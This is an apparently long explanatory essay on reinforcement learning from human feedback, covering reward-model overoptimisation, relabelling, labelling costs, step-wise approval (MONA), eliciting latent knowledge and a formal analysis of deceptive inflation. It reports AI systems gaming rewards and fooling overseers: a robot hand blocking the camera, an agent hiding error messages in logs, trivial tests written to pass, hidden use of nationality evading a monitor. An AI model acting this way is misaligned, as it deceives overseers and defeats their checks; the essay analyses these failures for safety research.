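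For any fixed level of error, the guarantee fails when there is a bad policy whose behaviour the training data barely cover. Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Labellers have marked down plenty of harmful answers, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Suppose these harmful cat-emoji answers make up one in 10,000 of the training data. They deserve a reward of 0 and the best answers deserve 1, but the reward model gives the cat-emoji answers 2 and is exactly right about everything else. Its average error is then 0.0002. A policy that maximises the reward model's score will give only harmful cat-emoji answers, and if 0 is the lowest possible reward, the policy's regret is 1.

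Every label in this example is correct. The reward model's average error is low because the average weights each mistake by how often the behaviour occurred in the old data, but the policy can produce that behaviour at any frequency. Designing the dataset more carefully in advance may not help. Fluri and colleagues show that when there are many bad policies whose behaviours don't overlap, no dataset is safe, because covering some of them well means covering others badly. They also show that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't guarantee safety if that policy was unlikely enough to give the bad answers.

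These are worst-case results. A dataset counts as unsafe if even one reward model with a low average error would lead to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri notes that deep learning often does much better than the worst case, and he calls the results weak evidence that current techniques aren't ready for high-stakes uses. The frozen Atari reward models and the falling gold scores show that something like this failure happens in practice. It is not yet known how often it happens, or under which conditions optimising an imperfect reward is safe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, counts these among the field's most important unsolved problems.

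### Why fresh labels help

A reward model is most reliable on the kinds of output it was trained on, which usually came from an earlier version of the policy. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that an untrained policy's outputs mostly deserve low scores, so the reward model is trained on few excellent ones. As the policy improves, its outputs move into the range where the reward model is least reliable. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) describes such reward models as "local" because they give useful judgements only near the current policy, so people have to label more behaviour as training goes on.

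In online relabelling, developers collect labels on the policy's current outputs, update the reward model, train the policy further, and repeat. An exploit becomes easier to catch as it spreads. If a harmful answer turns up once in 10,000 outputs, a labeller who reads 20 outputs has about a 0.2% chance of seeing it. Once the policy gives that answer half the time, the labeller will see it about ten times, and the next reward model will learn to score it low. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When labels arrived throughout training, scores sometimes dropped for a while as a policy found a loophole, particularly when the labels were noisy.

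The Interactive Agents Team trained an AI system that follows spoken-style instructions in a simulated house, using two rounds of human feedback. People first asked it to build towers in 55,000 episodes and marked where it made progress or went wrong. The team trained the system with a reward model built from those marks, then collected another 66,000 episodes with the improved system and repeated the process. The system improved in both rounds, and after the second it was better than people at building towers.

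Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula how much relabelling should help. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, each round gains (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)), and the k rounds together gain

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

Relabelling therefore adds β × d × log k to the gold score, so at a given d, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The formula also puts the peak k times further out. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to hold only up to some number of rounds. Relabelling also does not reduce ordinary noise, which affects α.

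In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment over four rounds, again with labels from a gold model. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round. First-round policies that moved very far from the starting model fell to negative gold scores. Fourth-round policies kept positive gold scores at that distance if the researchers had restarted from the original model each round. For most versions, the gains tailed off after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

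Pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round failed to unlearn bad behaviour, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Pooling gives the reward model both more labels and newer ones, but newer labels seem to help even without the increase in number, since reward models trained only on the latest round's labels also led to much better policies than those from the first round.

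If developers relabel so often that people judge every episode before it affects the policy, the reward model has nothing left to predict, and the method becomes direct human reward. Switching from regular relabelling to direct human reward therefore removes only the gap that remains after several rounds, and it requires people to label every episode. Neither method catches an exploit that the labellers themselves like, because they will rate it highly in every round and each new reward model will learn to do the same.

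## Training without a reward model: methods, labour, time and competitiveness

Standard learning algorithms can train on direct human reward. They work from the policy's outputs and the scores those outputs earned, and the scores can come from a program, a reward model or a person. The hard part is getting people to score every episode while training is paused.

### How a score changes the policy

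Most of these algorithms use a policy gradient. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. After collecting some outputs and their scores, the algorithm moves the policy's parameters in the direction

average of f × ∇ log π(a|s)

where f is the score and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that raises the probability of that output fastest. A positive score makes the output more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and a larger score means a larger change. The algorithm has to calculate how the parameters affect the policy's probabilities, but it needs no formula for f, which is why a person can supply it.

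Imagine a policy that can only give summary A or summary B of the tenancy agreement, with one parameter for each, and that gives B 40% of the time. It gives B, and a labeller who has read the whole agreement scores that summary +1. With a step size of 0.5, one update raises the probability of B to about 55%. A score of −1 would have lowered it to about 27%.

Scores also need a benchmark. If labellers mark out of ten, even a poor answer gets a positive score, so the update makes it more likely. Better answers get bigger increases, and the policy still improves on average, but slowly. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better an action was than what the policy usually achieves in the same situation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple way to estimate it. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, and the advantage of answer i is

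A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

This would suit human labellers. If one person scores all 16 answers two points too low, the mean also falls by two points and the advantages stay the same. A bias towards confident-sounding answers would still distort the advantages, because it raises only some of the 16 scores.

### Learning from live feedback

Researchers trained systems on live human feedback long before chatbots. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, a trainer watches the system act and gives positive or negative feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) explain in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that TAMER learns to predict the trainer's feedback and then picks the action with the highest prediction. It therefore contains a reward model, rather than using the human feedback directly as the reward.

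MacGlashan and colleagues' own system, COACH, works without a reward model and puts the trainer's feedback straight into the policy gradient. They designed it after an experiment in which workers on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing green cells. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and it behaved accordingly for two episodes. In the third episode, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers gave the first step of this route an average of 9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright, and −10.8 if it had been good.

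So the same action earned praise or criticism depending on what the dog had done before. The trainers' scores were inconsistent because they were praising improvement, which is a sensible way to teach. But this causes trouble if the algorithm treats praise as a reward to accumulate. A dog that gets a treat for each step towards the goal, and no equal punishment for each step back, can collect more treats by walking in circles than by reaching the goal. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which such cycles often appeared.

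COACH avoids this by interpreting feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than the learner's current behaviour. A dog trainer, for example, should praise a mediocre action if the dog usually does worse and criticise it if the dog usually does better. Praise for a good action should fade once the dog does it reliably. If trainers give feedback of this form, COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. The researchers used it to teach five behaviours to a wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds.

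In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH to neural networks. Their system learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from raw pixels and 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. To reduce the feedback needed, they first trained the image-processing part of the network without any. They also spread each piece of feedback over the preceding actions, because trainers react about a second late and often don't react at all. Finally, they stored feedback so that the system could learn from it several times.

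Reusing feedback saves labour, but the stored feedback was given on an older policy. The algorithm corrects for this by giving more weight to old actions that the current policy is more likely to take. But it can't update the feedback itself, and a trainer who praised a mediocre action in the first minute might criticise it in the tenth.

### Asking which version did better

People can also guide training by comparing outputs rather than scoring each one. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) describes a method that makes a small random change to all of the policy's parameters and has the old and new versions attempt the same kind of task. Several people compare each pair of attempts. If 70% prefer the new version's attempt, inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives a difference in reward of log(0.7/0.3),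 or about 0.85. The algorithm averages these differences over many pairs. It moves the parameters towards the new version if the average is positive and away from it if the average is negative, then tries another random change.

The method assumes very little about the task, but it may need an enormous number of comparisons. Let d be the number of parameters, H the number of steps in an episode, T the number of updates, N the number of pairs per update and M the number of people who compare each pair. Zhang and Ying prove that the policy's remaining distance from a local optimum (measured by the squared size of the gradient) is at most proportional to

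H × d/T + d² × √(log M)/√M + H × d^1.5/√N

If d doubles, keeping each term the same size takes twice as many updates, eight times as many pairs per update and, ignoring the logarithm, 16 times as many people per pair, which makes 256 times as many comparisons in total. This is an upper bound, and the method may need far fewer in practice. It did better than standard methods in Zhang and Ying's own simulations. But the bound is not a useful guarantee for a language model with billions of parameters. An ordinary policy gradient uses each score more efficiently, because the algorithm can calculate how every parameter affected the probability of the output the person scored.

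Human rankings can also be used to improve a single image without changing the network that generates it. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (2023), people rank images from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and an algorithm uses the rankings to adjust the latent embedding, a set of numbers from which the generator builds the image. This improves the image's detail.

### Why direct preference optimisation is a different proposal

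DPO, the best-known way to do without a separate reward model, comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It starts from the quantity that RLHF maximises, which is the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model. For any reward function r, the policy that maximises this quantity is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the next step, which is to rearrange the equation so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

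r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the unknown Z(x) cancels. Developers can therefore fit the policy itself to the labellers' choices. For a comparison in which the labeller picked A over B, the penalty is

−log σ(β × log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β × log(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

where σ is the logistic function. At the start of training the policy equals the starting model, both logarithms are zero and the penalty is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the penalty falls to 0.63. There is no reinforcement learning in this, only the kind of fitting that developers would otherwise have done for the reward model.

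However, ordinary DPO still learns from a fixed set of comparisons and, like a reward model, can be overoptimised. In this respect, the original paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, is accurate. With direct human reward, people would have to judge the policy's current outputs.

Developers can get closer to direct human reward with online versions of DPO, which collect fresh comparisons as training proceeds. If people compared every pair of answers the policy generated, the two methods would be nearly the same. But Zhang and Ying point out that DPO's derivation holds only if the result of each action is certain, as when a language model adds a word to its own text. The results of a web search are uncertain, so the derivation doesn't cover an agent that searches the web.

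### How many hours it would take

Early RLHF was small enough for people to have scored all of it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that training InstructGPT took about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 episodes, and that people could label every episode by hand. At two minutes per episode, this would take 10,000 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for a hundred people.

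Training on reasoning problems needs far more episodes. R1-Zero, the experimental model that DeepSeek trained before R1 using only automatic checks, went through 10,400 training steps with 512 answers in each, or 5.3 million answers in total. At ten minutes each, judging them would take about 887,000 hours. Ten minutes may be too little if labellers have to read the reasoning as well as the result. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an average length of about 5,400 tokens for the 800,000 answers that DeepSeek later collected for training R1. In English prose that would be roughly 4,000 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read.

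The table below gives these totals and two others. The times per output are assumptions, and a year of full-time work is 2,000 hours.

| What people would score | Outputs | Time per output | Total hours | Years of full-time work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's episodes | 300,000 | 2 minutes | 10,000 | 5 |
| The steps of R1's training that used general preferences | 205,000 | 10 minutes | 34,000 | 17 |
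| R1-Zero's answers | 5.3 million | 10 minutes | 887,000 | 444 |
| The same number of long agent tasks | 5.3 million | 2 hours | 10.6 million | 5,300 |

DeepSeek puts the computing for R1-Zero at $202,000, excluding the cost of the base model and assuming chips rented at $2 an hour each. Labour for 887,000 hours would cost more than the computing at any wage above 23 cents an hour. At $20 an hour it would cost about $18 million, or 88 times as much. A large developer could afford this for one training run, though less easily for the many experimental runs that usually come before it. It might have more trouble finding enough people who can check competition mathematics.

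The second row of the table is a more reasonable version of the proposal. R1's final stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used rewards for general preferences only in the last 400. If those steps had 512 outputs each, as the earlier ones did, people would have had to score at most 205,000 outputs, and fewer if automatic checks handled the reasoning problems among them. DeepSeek stopped at 400 steps because training longer on its preference reward model led to reward hacking, in which the reward rose while the model got worse at programming problems. If people had supplied the scores, DeepSeek might have wanted more steps, which would have required proportionally more labour.

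### How long training would have to wait

Adding labellers reduces the delay only up to a point, because with direct human reward people must score the policy's outputs before it can be updated and produce the next ones. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps had to wait ten minutes for labels, the waiting alone would take 72 days, however many people the company hired.

DeepSeek actually generated 8,192 answers at a time and divided them at random among 16 steps, so training would have paused for labels only 650 times. With a labeller for every answer, the pauses would have added about four and a half days to the 198 hours that the training took. They would also have left 512 rented chips idle, at a cost of about $111,000, which is small compared with the wages.

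But this schedule needs 8,192 labellers on duty around the clock, or about 25,000 people working in three shifts. They would score for ten minutes and then wait about 18 minutes for the next answers, unless they also served other training runs. With a thousand labellers on duty, training would pause for a total of 37 days. If the same person scores all 16 answers to a question, so that a harsh labeller's habits cancel out, each pause lasts 160 minutes and the total goes back up to 72 days.

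Delays are longer for agent tasks that last for hours. If people need two hours to review each episode, 650 pauses add up to 54 days, and at eight hours per review they add up to 217 days. Developers could shorten the delay by training the policy on older episodes while people review the new ones. DeepSeek's procedure already does this to a small extent, since by the last of the 16 steps the policy differs from the one that wrote the answers. But the longer the lag, the more the labels describe behaviour that the policy no longer produces.

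Reviewing work usually takes much less time than doing it. Leike gives the example of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, where a paper typically takes over 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Separate committees still agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. At that ratio, people could review a week of human work in about half an hour. The example is encouraging about the time reviews take, but it's weaker evidence about their quality, because the conference rejects most papers and two committees would often agree by chance.

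A single score for a long episode also contains little information. If an agent takes 200 actions and gets 4 out of 10, the score doesn't show which actions were bad, and the algorithm can learn this only by comparing many episodes. Scoring each action separately would help, but people would need to make as many as 200 judgements per episode.

### Asking people only about the difficult cases

Much of this labour would go into easy judgements that a machine could make just as well. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses people only where a machine is likely to be wrong. A language model labels a set of paired answers, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels and rank the pairs by how well its scores match them. Labels that closely match the scores are mostly right, while those that strongly contradict them are probably wrong, so the method reverses the latter without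 human review. People label some of the uncertain pairs, and then the researchers train a new reward model on the improved labels and repeat the process.

On two standard datasets of human preferences, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human labels. Models trained on the resulting data did better than models trained on the fully human-labelled data. If 7% were also enough for R1-Zero's answers, the 887,000 hours would fall to about 62,000. That is only a guess, because the datasets were fixed and contained ordinary preference judgements rather than long chains of reasoning from a changing policy.

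Selective labelling reduces labour more than it reduces delay. If every batch contains a few answers that need a person, training still has to stop for them, and a company with enough labellers to score a whole batch at once would wait just as long as before. The method also uses a reward model to decide which answers people score. If the language model and the reward model share a mistake, they will agree with high confidence and no person will check the answer. Someone who distrusts learned models, and so wants people to score everything, would have reason to object.

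### Why people can't score everything a planner considers

In the utility version of the proposal, people score possible futures, and a planner uses the scores to choose what to do. The number of futures grows very quickly as the planner looks further ahead. With ten options at each step, a planner that looks six steps ahead has a million plans to compare. Even if each plan led to only one outcome, scoring them at two minutes each would take 33,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work, for a single decision. By comparison, R1-Zero's millions of answers covered its whole training run.

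To show people only its most promising plans, the planner would have to estimate how people would score the others. In practice, a network trained on earlier human scores would make that estimate, and such a network is a reward model. TAMER, a small-scale example, chose each action using predicted human feedback. Later researchers combined its learned reward with an algorithm that planned several steps ahead, which also required a model of how the environment would respond.

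Picking the best of a million plans would also favour plans that the reward model overrates, as best-of-n sampling does. If people checked the winning plan before the system acted, they would catch the errors they can recognise and would judge only one plan per decision. But they would not recover good plans that the model had underrated, and they might not foresee what the winning plan would lead to.

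### Whether developers would choose it

In a 2020 comparison of proposals for building safe advanced AI, the researcher Evan Hubinger distinguished training competitiveness from performance competitiveness, and a method can have one without the other. A method is training-competitive if it requires little enough money and time for developers to choose it over rival methods. It is performance-competitive if the resulting system is as capable as one trained with those methods.

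Human scoring is not training-competitive for tasks with a known answer. A labeller who never makes mistakes would give R1-Zero's answers to mathematics problems the same scores as the automatic check did, so the developer would spend 887,000 hours of labour without getting a better system.

Automatic checks don't cover everything, however. R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. To make R1's answers easier for people to read, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which corrected the mixing but slightly reduced the model's performance. For many tasks nobody can write an automatic check, but human scoring can cover those that people can judge.

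On those tasks, the main competitor to human labellers is an AI judge. To build R1's reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had an earlier model compare each pair of answers four times, with the order randomised, and kept 66,000 pairs in which the preference was clear. That is at least 264,000 judgements, which would take people 8,800 hours at two minutes each. AI judges can also run at any hour and score thousands of answers at once. Xu and colleagues warn that the quality of AI judges depends on the wording of their instructions, the difficulty of the task and the judge's own biases, and that the cases they get wrong are often the ones that matter most when adapting a model to a particular use. This seems to be the best practical argument for human scores, but it only supports using people for those cases.

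Leike suggests that a developer might accept more expensive training for a system that only does alignment research inside the company. Such a system doesn't compete with less carefully trained products, so the extra cost matters less as long as the research stays affordable. The same might be true of a system for some other narrow, high-stakes use, but a general-purpose product does face that competition.

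Performance competitiveness is harder to assess. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so a policy trained on human scores can surpass what its labellers could produce, but it is limited where they can't tell which answer is better. DeepSeek made a related argument that training on human examples of reasoning would keep a model from finding better methods that people don't use. Automatic checks left R1-Zero free to reason in any way that led to right answers, and its accuracy on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Labellers who scored only the final answers would have left it just as free, but if they had scored the reasoning, they might have marked down methods that looked strange to them, including some that worked.

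### Approving steps instead of rewarding outcomes

Some researchers think it would be safer to give up those strange methods. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied what happens when approval of each step replaces reward for the outcome. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learns to choose actions that maximise the current reward plus all the expected later ones. It can therefore learn to do something unremarkable now because it will make a high score easier to get later, even if no overseer would have understood why. Under MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the policy learns only from

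reward for this step + approval for this step

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The policy can still follow long plans, but only because the overseer thinks that each step is a good idea.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. A model trained with MONA, using the same source of reward, earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

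In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, but a monitor for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. In one example, the model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. The model trained with MONA did about as well as it could without knowing the nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

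The approval in these experiments came from language models and simple programs, so the results are not evidence about human approval in particular. Two of the three experiments also had only two steps per episode. The third used a small grid world where an agent could block a camera to collect the same reward twice. The agent trained with MONA didn't cheat there either, while agents that optimised over longer horizons did.

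It mattered that the approval didn't depend on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the hidden use of nationality came back. This complicates the idea of a perfect labeller who sees everything that happened. Knowing the result helps a labeller judge an episode, but rewarding the policy for results can also train it to achieve them in ways the labeller doesn't notice.

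Approving steps takes more human judgements per episode, but each one is shorter, and people can make it before the rest of the episode has happened. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step as large as overseers can evaluate accurately. For important decisions, the overseer could be a research team or a prediction market.

MONA's drawback is reduced performance competitiveness. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it at the time. Because of this drawback, and because they considered the worst failures of existing systems limited, they didn't recommend MONA for those systems when they wrote in January 2025. They presented it as preparation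 for much more capable ones.

MONA also does nothing about a fault contained in a single step, such as the stored tax codes in the payroll program.

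## Accurate judges who see only part of what happened

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early failure of human feedback. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and the evaluators judged its attempts from video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed from the camera's angle to be holding it, and the evaluators gave these attempts good marks. The policy learned to put the hand between the ball and the camera.

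The evaluators may have reasoned well. They knew what they wanted, and a hand that covers a ball on video often is holding it, but they didn't know there was a gap between the hand and the ball. The policy could learn this behaviour without any intent to deceive, because putting a hand in front of a ball is easier than grasping it and earned the same reward. Labellers who never make a mistake in reasoning would have given the same marks unless they had seen the hand from another angle.

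### A vault with a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a more dangerous version of the problem. Its example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system searches through possible sequences of actions, uses a network to predict what the vault's camera would show for each one, and carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people would rate highest. This is the utility version of the proposal for human labellers, except that people rate footage instead of outcomes. In the paper, a second network imitates people's ratings, but the problem would be the same if people rated every video themselves.

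Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might replace the diamond with a fake, or put a photograph of it over the camera lens. The footage would then look exactly as it would if the diamond were safe, so even perfect judges would have to give it the same score.

The planner may well choose the photograph. Suppose people score footage 1 if it ends with the diamond in view and 0 otherwise. The best honest plan has a 95% chance of scoring 1, because a skilled thief sometimes succeeds, while the photograph has a 99% chance. The planner therefore picks the photograph, even though people have described every video correctly.

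More labellers don't help if they all watch the same camera. Dietrich and List found that when people share one body of evidence, a majority's reliability is limited by the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. That probability is at least roughly fixed in a courtroom, but the planner in the vault can lower it, because it searches for plans that produce footage that looks good, and some of those plans work by making the footage misleading.

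Extra people would help if they saw or understood different things, since each could then label the cases they understood. Extra cameras would help too, and for the robot hand a second one would probably have been enough. Christiano and colleagues agree that independent sensors are a sensible precaution, but they don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might find a plan that fools every sensor at once, and they dislike having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. In their worst case, the system incapacitates the people who come to check on the vault and writes their report for them, and they are looking for methods that work even then.

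Their preferred approach is to get the missing information from the prediction network. If the network correctly predicts that a camera with a photograph over its lens will show a diamond, it must somehow represent the photograph. Developers could add a component, called a reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

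However, at least two kinds of reporter would answer all the training questions correctly. A direct translator answers using the prediction network's information about the vault. A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the footage. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, and people can't label those cases correctly. So flawless labels don't determine which reporter the developers will get. If the labels contain any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

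Developers could try to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewers do, such as a person who secretly tampers with the vault and then labels the result. Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could pass this test by simulating a person who checks for every trick that people can think of. That reporter would still fail if the system used a trick that relied on physics nobody understands. The method therefore isn't guaranteed to work, though it may still work in practice, and they didn't claim to know which reporter training would produce.

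### Estimated return and true return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the problem mathematically. Let s be the full history of an episode, meaning the sequence of world states it went through. Its true return G(s) is the total reward that people would give it if they saw everything. What they actually see is an observation o, such as a video or a log. They then have a belief B(s|o), which is the probability they give to each history that might lie behind o, and they value the observation at the average

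estimated return of o = sum over all s of B(s|o) × G(s)

People choose between two observations according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these estimates in place of the true returns. Write G_obs(s) for the estimated return of what people see when s happens. Lang and colleagues show that if each state always produces the same observation, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs instead of G, apart from an irrelevant constant. Training then maximises the policy's average G_obs, called J_obs, while people want a high average G, called J.

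The result extends to direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, and to rewards that humans give directly. If labellers score each episode at their honest estimate of its return, the policy receives G_obs as its reward without a reward model having to learn it.

People can be wrong in two directions. The overestimation error of an episode is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, each relative to some reference policy:

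- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because people are more mistaken about it.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower J. People get a truer picture of its good work, but it does less good overall.

Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. If the student spends the whole hour going through last week's work in detail, the adviser is better informed, but they have no time to discuss what to do next.

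The main theorem again assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Take a policy that is truly best but doesn't have the highest J_obs, and one that has the highest J_obs but isn't truly best. Relative to the truly best policy, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy,

J_obs − J = average overestimation error − average underestimation error

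Switching from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the gap J_obs − J grows. It can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. A rise in overestimation together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation together with a lower J is overjustification.

The theorem sets no limit on how much harm either failure does. It holds for any beliefs people might form from what they see, including sensible ones.

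### An agent that hides its error messages

In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs software on someone's computer, and people judge its work from a log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. A failure normally leaves an error message in the log, but the agent can add a short instruction that discards error messages and keeps success messages. Suppose people dislike a hidden failure slightly more than a visible one, so it subtracts 6.

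The total return is then 11 for success, −4 for a visible failure, −5 for a hidden failure and 1 for stopping after the driver. If the log ends after the driver, people can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. If they think both are equally likely, they score the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Hiding a failure therefore lowers the true return from −4 to −5 but raises the score people give from −4 to −2.

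The table compares the agent's options in two situations. "Suspicion" is the probability people assign to a hidden failure when they see a silent log.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True return, 50% chance of success | Estimated return, 50% suspicion | True return, 10% chance of success | Estimated return, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
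| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation succeeds half the time, the best policy is to try it and show any errors, but training on people's judgements produces an agent that hides them, which is called deceptive inflation. Hiding errors scores better than showing them as long as the probability people give to a silent log concealing a failure is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for a hidden failure. Here r is 1, so the threshold is 83%, and people who put that probability at 80% will still train the agent to hide failures.

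Greater suspicion can cause the opposite problem. When the installation succeeds only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the driver, but people are 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Training then produces overjustification, in which the agent openly attempts an installation that will probably fail, because people rate a visible failure above a silent log. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, stopping is best, but ordinary RLHF will not teach the agent to stop, however suspicious people are.

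Lang and colleagues simulated this example with a synthetic human, and the policy switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion they had predicted. This confirms their algebra but doesn't test their assumptions about people, although they also cite experiments in which language models learned to mislead evaluators.

The gap between J_obs and J disappears if people know the agent's exact policy and reason perfectly about its environment, because they could then work out its average performance without reading any logs. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. Even if people did know the policy, their scores for individual episodes could still be wrong. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and the agent currently tries it with errors hidden in 45% of episodes and stops after the driver in 10%. Hidden failures then occur in 22.5% of episodes, so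 a silent log conceals a failure 69% of the time. Labellers who know this will value silence at about −3.2, which is still better than a visible failure, so training on their scores will encourage the agent to hide more.

In this example the problem would eventually correct itself, but only if labellers kept track of how often the agent hides errors, which they can't see in the logs. Once the agent hid errors more than ten times as often as it stopped, accurate suspicion would pass 83% and hiding errors would no longer increase its reward.

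### Correcting for what people believe

If developers knew what behaviour people believed they were rating, they could apply the feedback to that behaviour instead of the actual one. The good marks for the robot hand would then reward grasping the ball, not hovering in front of it.

To see how far this can go, Lang and colleagues suppose that developers know people's beliefs exactly and have unlimited comparisons. The developers can then recover the estimated return of every observation, up to a constant, and have to work back from there to the true return. The difficulty is that different return functions may produce the same estimates. If B is the table of beliefs written as a matrix, the remaining ambiguity is

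ker B ∩ im Γ

Here im Γ is the set of return functions obtained by summing rewards for individual states, and ker B is the set of functions whose estimated value is zero for every observation. Adding a function that is in both sets to the true return changes what the policy should do without changing the feedback. If the only function in both sets is zero everywhere, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant.

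In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the instruction that discards errors. Suppose people think the two cases equally likely and value both at 10. Their feedback reveals only the average, so it would be the same if they valued ordinary success at −90 and success with errors discarded at 110. A developer who inferred those values would train the agent to discard errors, even with a perfect model of what people believed.

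In a similar example, the rewards can be worked out without ambiguity. The agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work, which leaves no message if it succeeds. A silent log therefore means either that NumPy is installed or that the agent never tried to install it. If people seeing a silent log are 90% confident that NumPy is installed, ordinary RLHF trains the agent to skip the installation, since it gets most of the credit anyway. If they are only 10% confident, ordinary RLHF trains the agent to print a long log that they would rather not read. However, if the rewards for states are assumed to add up, it can be inferred from the other logs that stopping after Python is worth 1. So if people think success and no attempt are equally likely and value the silent log at 3.5, a silent success must be worth 6.

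Lang and colleagues ran two versions of each example, four in all. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while RLHF with a correct model of people's beliefs found it in three. One of those three was a version of the CUDA example where the theory predicted ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of people's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. When there is ambiguity, the corrected method can choose a return function that leads to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF would.

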